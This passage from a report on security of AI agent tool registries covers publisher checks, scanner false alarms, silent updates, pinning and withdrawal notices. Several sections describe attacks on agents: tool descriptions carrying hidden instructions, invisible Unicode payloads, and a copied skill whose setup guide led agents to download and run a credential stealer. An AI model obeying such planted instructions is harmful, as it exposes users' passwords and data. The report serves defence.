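Banning a publisher can be very effective when a few people cause most of the trouble, as with the single campaign behind most ClawHub malware, but a banned publisher can open another account. ClawHub requires GitHub accounts to be at least a week old, which only makes an attacker wait, and a longer minimum would help only a little. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) describes a publisher whose account was 68 days old and had 156 skills. A scanner flagged 55.8% of them, compared with 26.1% on average. A domain costs more than an account, but only a few dollars a year.

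A registry can make new accounts less useful without knowing who owns them. If new accounts could publish only five skills a day, the seven accounts that put 386 malicious skills on ClawHub in one day would have needed 12 days, or the attackers would have needed 78 accounts to publish them all in one day. Koi disclosed the campaign the day after those skills were published. The limit would be a small burden on honest publishers if it ended after a few months. It should end at some point, because prolific publishers are not necessarily careless. The most prolific publisher in *Agent Skills in the Wild* had 672 skills, and a below-average share of them were flagged.

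Requiring publishers to show identity documents would make a ban harder to escape, but criminals can use stolen documents or pay someone else to register. They would still have to do this again after every ban, so the requirement would probably deter small-time offenders more than organised groups.

#### Finding someone to hold liable

Knowing a volunteer's legal name is of little use to a victim, because under EU law the volunteer owes the customer almost nothing. An attacker would be liable but is unlikely to have registered under a real name, and may live where the victim can't sue. If a publisher sells a server, a customer may have a valid claim and the seller may be able to pay. Registries therefore have good reason to collect legal names from sellers, but little reason to collect them from volunteers. Marketplaces that take payments usually need to know whom they are paying anyway.

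#### Stolen accounts

Verifying a publisher's identity doesn't protect users if someone else is using the account, and it may make things worse because users trust a verified name more. Leaked tokens create this risk. Li and Gao examined 5,659 configuration examples on mcp.so and found leaked tokens, including nine for GitHub accounts. Five of the nine still worked, and three of those gave broad access.

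A registry therefore has reason to protect publishers' accounts as well as check who owns them. The official registry already lets publishers release servers through GitHub's automated build service, which proves its identity anew for each release, so the publisher has no long-lived token to leak. A registry could also require a second login step and email the owner about every new release. If an account is stolen, a registry that knows the real owner has someone to contact and a way to decide who gets the account back.

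#### Pseudonymous volunteers

A volunteer may have good reasons not to give a legal name, such as an employer who disapproves of side projects or a fear of harassment. An identity check takes time and perhaps money, and the volunteer earns nothing from the server. The registry would also have to store identity documents, which could leak. For these reasons, some volunteers would leave. GitHub's registry lists 57 servers, while mcp.so lists more than 17,000, which suggests how small a catalogue can become if it admits only established companies.

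A legal name would tell the company little, because it has never heard of the volunteer, though supporters of identity checks could argue that it deserves to know who it is trusting with its appointments. Several years of careful releases under one pseudonym would be more informative, and a registry can confirm that the same account made them all.

A registry could ask all publishers to prove control of an account, and ask for further proof only from those who charge money or claim to represent a known organisation. The calendar server's listing could then show that the same GitHub account has published every version and that nobody has checked who owns it. An administrator who wants a named supplier can choose another server.

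## How a registry can review tools before listing them

The company can learn who released the calendar server by checking the publisher's account, but somebody has to examine the server itself to determine whether it is safe. An open registry lists almost everything and removes the worst entries afterwards. A curated catalogue admits only tools that meet its operator's criteria. An automated gate runs every submission through scanners, and the results determine whether the tool is listed and with what warning.

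| | Open registry | Curated catalogue | Automated gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Official MCP Registry | ChatGPT Directory, ToolHive | ClawHub |
| Check before listing | Control of the name | Written criteria, scans, sometimes human review | Scans of every submission |
| Tool with a security flaw | Stays | May fail review | May stay, with a warning |
| Main cost | Others have to do the checking | Some honest publishers wait or stay out | False alarms and missed attacks |

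### The open registry

The maintainers of the official MCP Registry remove servers only for illegal content, malware, spam, or failure to work at all. They keep buggy servers, duplicates and servers with security vulnerabilities. According to their moderation policy, users "should assume minimal-to-no moderation".

Nobody reads the volunteer's code before the registry lists the calendar server. The name check and limits on the length of text fields keep out some spam. After that, the registry depends on complaints. Model Context Protocol (2025) explained when the registry launched that anyone can report a server on GitHub and the maintainers can then block it. Many of the npm servers in Afsar's random draw never started, which shows that the maintainers don't thoroughly enforce even their short list of rules.

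The best argument for keeping vulnerable servers in the registry is that the danger often depends on where a server runs, which the registry's operators can't know. An open registry also lets subregistries built on the same entries apply different standards, so a hospital can choose a strict one and a hobbyist a loose one. If one subregistry wrongly rejects a calendar server, the others can still list it.

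Listing tools without reviewing them works only if someone downstream checks them. Package hosts can scan the files that publishers upload, but they never receive the code of a remote server, so checking remote servers falls to subregistries and the makers of host applications.

OX Security tested how much marketplaces check submissions by sending eleven of them a server that demonstrated an attack. Nine accepted it, according to results published in April 2026. The server contained no real malware, according to the Russian technology magazine Xakep, and some of the marketplaces that accepted it had hundreds of thousands of visitors a month. OX Security says that the nine accepted it without review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it, which leaves the outcome at the eleventh unclear.

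The result is evidence that a stranger could get a server listed without anyone looking at it, but one harmless submission per marketplace can't measure how well scanners catch real malware. GitHub's success also had a drawback, because a registry that lists only established companies would probably have turned away the volunteer as well.

### The curated catalogue

The operator of a curated catalogue can exclude a tool without proving that its publisher is dishonest. Anthropic doesn't list software that transfers money or serves advertisements, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* contain similar bans. A reviewer can tell much more easily whether a tool transfers money than whether its publisher plans to steal it. The ban also limits the damage if a dishonest publisher's tool is listed anyway.

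Both companies have rules about tool descriptions, the text that attackers use for tool poisoning. Anthropic rejects descriptions that tell its model, Claude, to call tools the user didn't ask for, fetch instructions from an outside source, or follow hidden instructions. OpenAI also forbids text that makes the model prefer one plugin over another. (A plugin in OpenAI's directory is a package that can contain an MCP server, skills or both.) These rules would exclude the adding tool from Invariant Labs' experiment, whose description contained false rules for using someone else's email tool.

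Publishers must also label what each tool can do. Claude can run a tool labelled read-only without confirming each call, but it always asks before running one labelled destructive. A wrong label can remove this safeguard. If the volunteer labelled the tool that creates events as read-only, the company's assistant could fill calendars without asking anyone. According to a set of answers Anthropic published for developers, missing labels were the most common reason for rejection, at 30%.

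OpenAI requires a further label for tools that reach the public internet or arbitrary destinations. An email tool that can write to anyone would need it. The label could help a host application detect a risky combination, but a calendar tool confined to one private account may not need it, even though strangers can fill the calendar with invitations.

#### How a submission gets in

To enter Anthropic's directory, the volunteer would need a paid Claude plan and a remote server, because Anthropic accepts local servers only as part of a plugin. Anthropic scans the submission automatically and normally lists it with the label "Community" before any person reviews it. It may later select tools that seem highly useful and have people test whether they work. Tools that pass get the label "Verified". Claude may recommend any tool in the directory during a chat, including those labeled only "Community".

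OpenAI checks the publisher's identity before it accepts a submission. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the publisher must also supply test cases and, if the server needs a login, a demonstration account. OpenAI then uses automated scans, manual review or both. Neither company's published requirements for remote servers include submitting the source code. Reviewers can call the calendar server's tools and compare the results with the descriptions, but they can't see what else the server does with the appointments it receives.

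The software company Stacklok requires every server in its ToolHive catalogue to be open source. Its *Registry criteria* also cover signed build records, pinned dependencies, automated tests and how quickly maintainers respond to problems. An issue left unanswered for three or four weeks is a warning sign. Other criteria have less to do with safety. Stacklok excludes common licences such as the GPL because they can complicate commercial use, and it considers stars, which are a poor guide to flaws.

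Suppose the calendar server connects to Google's calendar service and the volunteer has no relationship with Google. OpenAI refuses plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to other companies' services. Anthropic wants publishers to own the service they connect to or to have a legitimate arrangement with its owner. Both might therefore reject the server, however good its code is. ToolHive could accept it, although having only one maintainer would count against it.

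The rule against unofficial connectors disadvantages volunteers, but it would resolve cases like the unofficial HubSpot servers on Smithery. It also reduces the number of strangers who handle users' data.

Curation is more attractive when a few tools account for most of the use, as they do among MCP servers. Careful human review of a few hundred popular tools could protect far more people than a superficial review of 20,000. It would do little for the company with the calendar server, because a tool with few users would be among the last reviewed.

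### The automated gate

ClawHub introduced automatic screening after the attacks of February 2026. *ClawHub Security Signals* analyses the latest versions of 67,453 skills on which the system had reached a verdict by 31 May. The paper is by employees of the OpenClaw Foundation and of NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

The system used three scanners. VirusTotal runs files through about 70 antivirus programs and checks web addresses against lists of known threats. A static scanner searches code and text for risky patterns. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses fixed rules and a language model to assess a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests. Another program, ClawScan, then gave a language model these results and information about the publisher, and the model classified the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious.

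OpenClaw has since changed the set of scanners. Its *Security Audits* lists SkillSpector and a scanner from Tencent, whose results feed into ClawScan's review. The review mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents are consistent. For example, a calendar skill should raise concern if it requests the browser's saved passwords, but not if it requests access to a calendar. Users see a result such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, and a separate risk level based on how much power the skill has. ClawHub also rejects skills that contain a type of file one of its scanners can't inspect.

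An automated gate applies the same checks to an unknown volunteer as to a large company, and it can keep up with the volume. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 67,453 skills would take a person almost 17,000 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work, and most of the skills would have changed by then.

Attackers can alter malicious packages to escape scanners. Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026, after screening had begun, and ClawHub had blocked none of them. Two posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and led users to password-stealing software for Macs. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the ClawHavoc skills, yet ClawHub's audit had passed one of them. The security company JFrog had publicly reported a third skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

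The other two skills worked without malware. One gave financial advice and always recommended products through links that could earn its publisher a commission. The second had users' agents pay cryptocurrency into a common pool, which its operator controlled and could use to buy a new token cheaply before the agents got any. An antivirus program has little to detect in either skill, so a reviewer has to understand the scheme and decide whether users would have agreed to it. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

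Five cases prove that malicious skills got through, but they don't give a miss rate. *MalSkills* reports 262 malicious skills, confirmed around March 2026, across ClawHub, Skills.sh and Skills Directory, three marketplaces that scan their skills. This count doesn't give a miss rate either, because a marketplace may flag a skill and still list it, and the ClawHub data came partly from an archive that also holds deleted skills.

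### Three scanners that rarely agree

The ClawHub data show how much the result depends on the choice of scanner. The last column of this table covers the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious.

| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Flagged among the 206 |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.75% | 150 |
| Static scanner | 6.57% | 26 |
| SkillSpector | 48.71% | 14 |

For any two of the three scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that at least one had flagged. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. Of the skills with any alert, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner. *ClawHub Security Signals* concludes that the scanners examine different kinds of risk and that no registry should rely on one alone.

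The 10.4% overlap between SkillSpector and the static scanner makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because SkillSpector flags about seven times as many skills. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the static scanner flagged, the overlap would have been only 13.5%, and it did flag 79% of them. VirusTotal and the static scanner provide better evidence of disagreement because they flag similar numbers of skills. Their overlap could have been as high as 85%, but it was 6.5%.

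SkillSpector's 14 out of 206 is misleading too. It had results for only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, and it flagged all 14. The paper attributes the low number to what the scanner is designed to look for, but these data don't show how many of the other 192 it would have flagged. The 206 verdicts are also uncertain, because a language model made them after seeing the scanners' alerts, and the published data include no human judgments to compare them with.

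A registry still has to decide which alerts should block a skill. If ClawHub had blocked only the skills that both VirusTotal and the static scanner flagged, it would have stopped 22 of the 206. Blocking skills that either one flagged would have stopped 154. Blocking every skill that any of the three scanners flagged would have removed more than half of the catalogue, including over a third of the skills that ClawScan classified as clean. One of these clean skills copies a user's meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100 because of the access it needs, while ClawScan classified it as clean because the copying is its stated purpose.

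A registry can resolve many such alerts by comparing the flagged skill with its project's documentation and code. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, report that ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its skills, Skills.sh 23% and Skills Directory 6%. They treat these as rates of supposedly malicious skills, although most of ClawHub's alerts in the May data meant only "suspicious". They then made this comparison for 2,887 pairings of a flagged skill with a GitHub repository, and only 15 pairings (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

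A skill that deletes files, for instance, makes more sense inside a well-documented backup program than on its own. But the 0.52% isn't the share of flagged skills that are malicious. The method needs a public repository, and the researchers had no reliable set of known attacks to test how many it would miss. An attacker can also take over a respectable project. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could have taken over, affecting 121 skills listed in the marketplaces.

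### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious tools are rare. Take the 98,380 skills collected by Liu and colleagues, who confirmed 157 as malicious. Suppose those were the only malicious ones, and that a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

- true alerts: 157 × 0.95 ≈ 149
- false alerts: 98,223 × 0.05 ≈ 4,911
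- share of alerts that are real: 149 ÷ (149 + 4,911) ≈ 3%

If the registry blocked every flagged skill, it would exclude about 33 skills from honest publishers for each malicious one. It could instead run a second scanner on the flagged skills. The table assumes that the two scanners are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, and that a person needs 15 minutes to check an alert.

| When a skill goes to a human reviewer | Malicious skills caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of review |
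|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner flags it | 149 | 4,911 | 3% | 1,265 |
| Both scanners flag it | 142 | 246 | 37% | 97 |
| Either scanner flags it | 157 | 9,577 | 1.6% | 2,433 |
| Always | 157 | – | – | 24,595 |

Requiring both scanners to agree cuts the reviewers' work from about eight hours per malicious skill to about 40 minutes, but the registry misses 15 malicious skills instead of 8. Sending a skill to review when either scanner flags it catches nearly all malicious skills but almost doubles the work. If the reviewers make no mistakes, no harmless skill stays blocked under any of these procedures, though thousands may have to wait.

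A second scanner helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 2,456 would remain and only 5% of the alerts would be real. This could easily happen if both scanners mistake powerful tools for malicious ones. Agreement between scanners that look for different things has the opposite problem, as with the 22 out of 206 on ClawHub. A second check works best when it looks for the same kind of attack by a different method.

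Liu and colleagues did this by scanning the text of skills and then running the suspicious ones. Of the skills the scan flagged, 3.7% were malicious, close to the 3% in the illustration. Another 605 behaved suspiciously when run, but human reviewers didn't confirm them as malicious. Most were legitimate tools with functions that look alarming, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. Human reviewers are most useful for telling such tools apart from attacks.

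#### How realistic the numbers are

*MalSkills* compared six scanners on 100 known malicious skills and 100 popular harmless ones. The researchers' own tool caught 92% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, rates similar to those of the scanner in the illustration. Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 96% but wrongly flagged 23%. At those rates, fewer than 1% of its alerts in Liu and colleagues' collection would point to malicious skills. The weakest scanner caught 4%. The results of the researchers' tool also depended on which language model it used. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it caught 95% and wrongly flagged 24%, while with DeepSeek-V3.2 it caught 71% and wrongly flagged 5%.

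The same tool raised far fewer false alarms in the researchers' scan of seven marketplaces than in the test. Its unconfirmed alerts covered only about 0.15% of the skills, and 65% of its alerts were real. The difference may arise because the harmless skills in the test were popular ones, which may do more than the average skill and so look riskier. A selective scanner can therefore avoid much of the problem in the illustration, though nobody knows how many malicious skills this one missed in the marketplaces.

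The share of real alerts also rises with the number of attacks. At the height of the ClawHavoc campaign, when Koi found 11.9% of ClawHub's skills malicious, 72% of the alerts from the scanner in the illustration would have been real. A registry could reasonably block flagged skills automatically during such a campaign and send them to human reviewers at quieter times. It would need to notice the campaign quickly, for example from a sudden rise in alerts or in submissions from new accounts.

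### Gatekeeping or openness

Reviews take up honest publishers' time. OpenAI doesn't promise a deadline or take requests for faster review. Anthropic charges nothing for a listing, but its human reviews take longer when the queue is long. A publisher also has to prepare documentation, a privacy policy and a support contact. A software company can treat this as part of launching a product, but a volunteer who earns nothing from a calendar server may decide not to submit it.

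Gatekeeping also gives large companies power over their possible competitors. Anthropic may refuse or remove any software for any reason, and OpenAI reserves a similar right. OpenAI wants plugins to offer something its own products don't, and it bars them from selling digital goods or subscriptions. These rules seem to protect OpenAI's business at least as much as its users' safety. OpenAI itself handles appeals from publishers it rejects.

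The volunteer can still reach users without being listed in Anthropic's directory, because users can connect Claude to an unlisted remote server by entering its web address. This limits Anthropic's power to shut a publisher out, but it also limits the protection the directory provides. An employee who follows a stranger's link can bypass the directory's checks, so the employer would have to restrict such connections itself.

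If no registry reviewed tools before listing them, the checking would fall to people who mostly can't do it, such as an administrator at a small company. A shared review also saves each company the cost of its own. Openness is a better argument against requiring every tool to pass a single review than against reviewing tools at all.

A review can also make users less careful than they should be. In the illustration, about 0.008% of the skills that pass the scanner are malicious, compared with 0.16% of all skills, so a pass is useful information. But the lower figure holds only if attackers don't adapt, and the label didn't make the dangerous skill that passed ClawHub's audit any safer. Users who grant a skill more access because it passed could end up worse off.

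A label should describe the review accurately. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Connector verification* described Verified tools as reviewed "for quality and security". Anthropic now says that its reviewers test quality and compatibility and that verification "isn't a security audit". The new wording is much more accurate, but many users will see only the checkmark. A more useful label for the calendar server would give the version, the date and the checks, for example "version 1.4, scanned automatically on 3 March, code not reviewed by a person".

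A registry can combine review models. It could scan all submissions, publish the findings, and automatically block only those with strong evidence of malware. Human reviewers could then concentrate on disputed alerts and on tools with many users or dangerous powers. The volunteer could still publish, and the company would know how little checking the calendar server had received. Anthropic's two labels already partly follow this approach, although Anthropic selects tools for closer review by how useful they seem rather than by how much harm they could do.

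Even a perfect review covers only the version the reviewer sees. A reviewer would have had good reason to approve any early version of the fake Postmark server.

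## How a registry can handle updates, warnings and withdrawals

A publisher can change a tool the day after it passes a review. The change may be an improvement, a mistake or an attack, and users may not hear about it. Silent drift is a change in a tool's text or in where it connects while its registered name stays the same.

### How often listed servers change

Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the official registry that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web addresses, and 40.6% had done so silently at least once. Most of the silent changes were probably new descriptions, since 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs. The 370 servers (4.2%) that had moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. If the calendar server did this, the company's appointments could end up on a machine that nobody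 at the company had approved.

Most moves to a new hosting company are probably routine, but the registry can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover by someone who has stolen the publisher's account.

These percentages exclude servers with only one version. Of all 21,643 servers in the registry, 21% changed something, 17% did so silently and 1.7% moved to a different host.

Anyone can look up changes to a server's registry entry. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning Published MCP Servers*, a publisher can't edit an entry after publication, so every change requires a new version. However, nobody has to tell a company that uses the server about the new version. The entries also don't record tool definitions, including the descriptions that the model reads, so a volunteer who hosts a calendar server can rewrite those descriptions without publishing a new version.

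A tool's behaviour can also change while its version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) describes repeated tests of the tools on 16 servers. In ten tests from day 22 onward, the same seven tools behaved differently than they had on the first day, although every server still had its original version number. The changes happened in the services behind the tools and were not necessarily malicious.

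Kraishan also found that servers with silent drift had about three times the odds of a high-severity alert. This is only a correlation. For this comparison, Kraishan did not correct the alerts for false alarms or account for code size, and larger projects may well have more alerts and changes. Kraishan suspects that disorganised projects have more of both. Preventing silent changes would not remove the flaws, but a registry could treat frequent silent changes as a reason to look at a server more closely.

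### How quickly a review goes out of date

Bharti followed the official registry for 89 days, from late April to late July 2026. About three-quarters of the entries never changed. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, but only 3.3% got a new description. These results are broadly consistent with Kraishan's 21%, although the studies cover different periods and count slightly different kinds of changes.

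New servers change most. Among the servers that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate of change was about three times as high in the first week as in the tenth. A review on the day of listing is therefore the most likely to go out of date, and a second review a few weeks later would be more useful than one would expect from the work involved.

Bharti also checked the verdicts of a scanner that assesses registry descriptions. Of 18,543 current verdicts, 747 (4.0%) applied to text that the registry no longer published. In about half of these cases, the publisher had changed the description after the scan. In the rest, the scanner had read an old copy, so its verdict was out of date from the start.

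Bharti recommends storing a hash of the text with each verdict and scanning again whenever the hash changes. This would require about 39 new scans a day, plus a regular check of the whole catalogue. Concentrating on the 5% of servers that had changed most often would catch only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, because few servers have any history of such changes.

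The scanner belongs to mcpindex.ai, Bharti's commercial service, which sells scans and so stands to gain from the advice to scan more often. Other researchers can check the counts of registry changes, because these come from public records and Bharti has released the data, but they can't check the 747 verdicts because the scanner's records are private. The study also covers only the registry's short descriptions, so it doesn't show how quickly the text that agents read goes out of date.

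### Copied skills that turned malicious

In July 2026 an attacker targeted skills.sh, the skill marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel, by following a clean first version with a harmful later one. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the attack.

On 2 July the attacker copied the entire public repository of Paperclip, an AI tool, from the real GitHub organisation, paperclipai, into one called getpaperclipai. The copied skills were identical to the originals, and by 5 July one of the copies had 2,264 installations on skills.sh.

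On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide in seven places in the repository, with instructions for agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched the computer for passwords and keys and sent them to the attacker. That same day, the skills reached eighth place on the marketplace's trending list.

A reviewer who read the skills on 5 July would have found nothing wrong. Even after 11 July, a reviewer who read only the main skill files might have approved them, because those files described ordinary tasks and directed the agent to the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. According to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, skills.sh has more than a million skills, so people can't reread every file after every change.

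Zenity noticed the campaign on 1 August. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report, 22 days after the skills became malicious.

#### Why 1.7 million installations are not 1.7 million victims

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations for this family of skills. The marketplace counts installations rather than people, so an automated system that sets up a fresh machine ten times a day and installs a skill each time adds ten to the count daily.

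The total also adds up several skills that many users probably installed together. On 11 July, the leading skill had about 7,800 installations and all six together had 46,600, almost six times as many. If most users installed all six, the 1.7 million would represent about 280,000 installations of the set. Zenity repeatedly found counts close to 300,000 for individual skills, which fits this explanation.

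Some people installed the skills before 11 July, while they were clean. Others had a malicious copy whose harmful part never ran, because their agents never tried to install Paperclip. Some installations may not have involved a real user, since more than 2,000 in three days is a lot for an unknown copy. Zenity doesn't know how many people lost data. Despite its headline, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* also explains that the figure doesn't count unique users.

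#### A warning that did not reach the marketplace

The same attacker had much less success on PyPI. Researchers spotted one malicious package in under two hours on 13 July and another within an hour on 20 July, and the public database OSV recorded both. Both packages sent stolen data to the same web address as the skills did. If somebody had searched skills.sh for that address on 13 July, the marketplace could have removed the skills almost three weeks earlier.

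As on ClawHub, the removal didn't delete existing copies. Zenity warns that these may remain on users' computers and in other catalogues. People who installed the skills have to delete them. If the malicious program ran, they also have to replace every password and key it could have read.

### Pinning and its limits

Pinning an installation to one exact version is the simplest defence against unwanted changes. A user who had pinned the Paperclip skills to the copies of 5 July would not have received the malicious setup guide.

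Pinning an MCP server to one release may not fix the versions of its dependencies, the packages that its code relies on. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports a case from the lab of Corelight, a security company, where an administrator's computer ran one fixed release of an MCP server. Over five weeks, that release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including one that handles encryption, although nobody had edited the settings.

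The administrator had pinned the server but not the packages it depended on. A lock file is the usual way to pin those packages. Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* explains that a good lock file gives the exact version of every package, including those that other packages need. Some lock files also contain hashes, so the installer can reject a file whose contents have changed. The server's developers had supplied a lock file with hashes, but uvx, the program that started the server, did not use it. Whenever uvx rebuilt the installation, it selected package versions from PyPI again.

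The assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused an existing installation, but uvx built a new one every couple of days. If an attacker had taken over one of the packages for only a few hours, a rebuild during those hours could have installed the malicious version. The servers in the lab had access to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation could bring in new packages even when the server's version had not changed. The sample was not random, so these figures can't be used to estimate the rate among all MCP servers.

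Freezing everything does stop packages from changing. Corelight installed five servers from lock files with hashes, started them directly and switched off update checks. The servers' packages stayed the same over two weeks and 457 starts.

But frozen code misses security fixes. In one of Corelight's frozen servers, 40 packages were older than the versions uvx would have chosen that day, and some of them were important for security. Every night, James Lagermann, who led the work, checks the servers he maintains, and he installs fixes the next morning. A small company that uses a volunteer's calendar server probably has nobody to do this.

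A company could compromise by waiting a few days before it installs ordinary updates. Even a one-day wait would have kept out both malicious PyPI packages, but not the Paperclip skills, which stayed malicious for three weeks. Delaying security fixes is also risky, because attackers can start exploiting a flaw as soon as it becomes public. Somebody therefore has to decide which updates to install immediately, and an attacker can label a malicious update as urgent.

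None of this works for a remote server, because the company can't keep an old version of the code running. It can still record the server's address and tool definitions and check whether they change.

### Five remedies for unsafe updates

The table lists five remedies a registry can offer beyond leaving each company to freeze its own tools. None of them is fully in place.

| Remedy | Exists now | Still missing | Who would have to act |
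|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded tool definitions | Programs that record them on the user's side | A record in the official registry | Protocol maintainers, registry, publishers |
| Readable differences between versions | Comparisons on the user's machine, and reviews of updates in Docker's catalogue | A comparison for every server in the official registry | Registry, makers of host applications |
| Fresh consent when a host changes | No requirement in MCP | A rule that pauses the server until someone agrees | Protocol maintainers, makers of host applications |
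| Withdrawal notice | A status that subregistries can copy | Delivery to installed copies | Subregistries, makers of host applications |
| Incident reports | Public databases for packages, and reports to single registries | A shared channel between registries | Registries, package hosts, security companies |

#### Recorded tool definitions

Kraishan recommends that the registry store tool definitions with each version. A host application could then check whether the calendar server's tools and their descriptions match those in the version the company approved.

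SEP-1766, a proposed change to MCP, would require every server to publish a hash for each tool. The proposal was still open on 1 May, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026). *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes integrity checks for tool definitions as part of a wider security layer, but it is an individual draft, not an adopted standard. Users can already install mcpseal, a small program that stores hashes of approved tools on their computer and checks for changes.

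The registry couldn't easily collect the definitions by itself, since about half of the npm servers in Afsar's random sample failed to start or needed a credential. Publishers would have to submit the definitions, and the host application would have to check that they match what the server sends.

Recorded definitions also don't show whether a tool's behaviour has changed. *ProbeID* proposes calling tools with fixed test inputs and comparing the answers with earlier ones. When tools turned harmful after approval in a simulated attack across 16 tasks, this check cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. It works best for tools whose answers should stay the same. A calendar's contents change, so the company would need a test calendar with fixed events.

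#### Readable differences

A changed hash shows that a description is different, but not whether the difference matters, so an administrator needs to see the old and new text together. If the calendar server's new description adds "times are in the user's local time zone", the administrator can accept the change in seconds. An added instruction for the model to include last month's appointments in every request should be just as quick to spot.

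Kraishan wants the registry to publish these differences in a form that host applications can process. mcpseal already shows old and new descriptions on the user's machine. In its own MCP catalogue, Docker pins servers to an exact version of their code. When a newer version arrives, two AI coding agents review the changes before a person decides. Docker acknowledges that text planted in the code could mislead the agents.

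Reviewing every update as a new submission can catch most malicious ones. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) reports an experiment in which a system that did this caught 92.5% of malicious skill updates. Without the new review, all of them would have passed because the skills had already been approved. The experiment covered only five kinds of attack.

Reviewing every update by hand would be too much work for the official registry. The 37,160 version changes in Kraishan's data averaged roughly 110 a day over about eleven months. At 15 minutes each, reviews would take about 28 hours of work a day. Automatic comparisons between versions could pass most updates, leaving people to examine those with new hosts, new powers or suspicious instructions.

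#### Fresh consent when a host changes

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that users consent to a server once, but its tool definitions can change at any time. An MCP server can announce that its tools have changed, but this only prompts the host application to fetch the new list. The protocol doesn't require the user to approve the new list. The paper also describes instructions hidden in special characters that people normally can't see, so an approval screen has to make them visible.

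Kraishan proposes requiring new consent for a move to a different host. This would rarely interrupt users, since Kraishan counted 441 such moves, about 1.2% of version changes. Rewritten descriptions were eleven times as common, and if the chat app prompted users about each of those as well, many would start clicking "accept" without reading.

The question should go to the administrator who approved the calendar server, because an employee trying to book a meeting wants to get past the dialog and has little reason to investigate a new web address. Until the administrator answers, the host application could keep using the old address if it still works, or pause the server.

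Host applications could store the approved address and package hash at installation and warn the user if either changes. Their makers could add this check without waiting for the registry.

#### A withdrawal notice that reaches installed copies

The official registry removes a server by changing its status to "deleted". Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* explains that the entry normally stays readable and that other catalogues may then drop it. Since early 2026, publishers have also been able to mark a version as deprecated or deleted and add a message of up to 500 characters, according to a copy of the registry's code history on GitCode. The volunteer could write, "Version 1.4 exposes private appointments. Install 1.5."

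The notice then has to reach other catalogues. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* expects them to fetch data about once an hour. They can request only the entries that have changed since a given time, and the response includes deleted entries. The documentation recommends, but doesn't require, that subregistries keep each server's status up to date. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* passes the status field on, so the information can reach host applications.

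An explicit status is important because servers often disappear from the registry for harmless reasons. Bharti found 885 servers that were missing at least once, but only 133 were still missing at the end of the study. A host application that treated every missing server as withdrawn would raise many false alarms.

Installed copies are the weakest point in this process because no rule requires a host application to check whether, for example, the calendar server on an employee's laptop is still listed in the registry. A delisted local server would keep running, and a delisted remote server would keep responding to requests.

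In a 2025 GitHub discussion, *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a member of the team behind NuGet, a package host run by Microsoft, worried that a slow subregistry could leave a dangerous server available after the official registry had removed it. They suggested a public log of deletions. A maintainer replied that removing malicious code was mainly the job of package hosts, but agreed that the registry probably needed some central control. No design for that control existed at the time, but the status field now provides part of it.

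Host applications could check the registry status of installed servers at every startup. They should block a server withdrawn as malware, but a clear warning may be better for one with a security flaw, because blocking it could interrupt important work. Automatic blocking would also let a registry switch off a tool for thousands of users by mistake, so administrators should be able to override it and publishers need a quick way to appeal.

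Stolen accounts are also a risk, because anyone who can publish a server can change its status in either direction, and changing it back to "active" erases the message. A thief could remove the volunteer's warning, or mark the safe versions as deleted and leave only the malicious one. The registry should at least prevent a publisher's account from reversing a removal that the maintainers ordered.

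#### Incident reports between registries

A withdrawal notice covers one entry in one registry, but an attacker may publish in several places. The Paperclip attacker used GitHub, PyPI and skills.sh, and a discovery on one platform did not lead to action on the others. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a campaign that placed copies of one file in seven locations, so removing one left the other six available.

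Registries would need a shared report that other catalogues can search automatically. For the Paperclip campaign, the report could have listed the names of the accounts and packages, the hashes of the malicious files and the web address that received the stolen data. The report should also give the dates when the tool was malicious, so that users know whether they need to change their passwords.

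OSV already does much of this for software packages, and registries could extend it to skills and remote servers. Someone would have to check reports before others act on them, since a competitor could submit a false one. A registry could hide a tool immediately if the report includes a hash of known malware, and have a person check all other reports.

### One calendar update, twice

Suppose all five remedies are in place and the company uses the volunteer's remote calendar server. Version 1.5 moves the server to a new host, either because the volunteer has changed hosting companies or because a thief has stolen the volunteer's GitHub account.

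| Step | Routine migration | Takeover |
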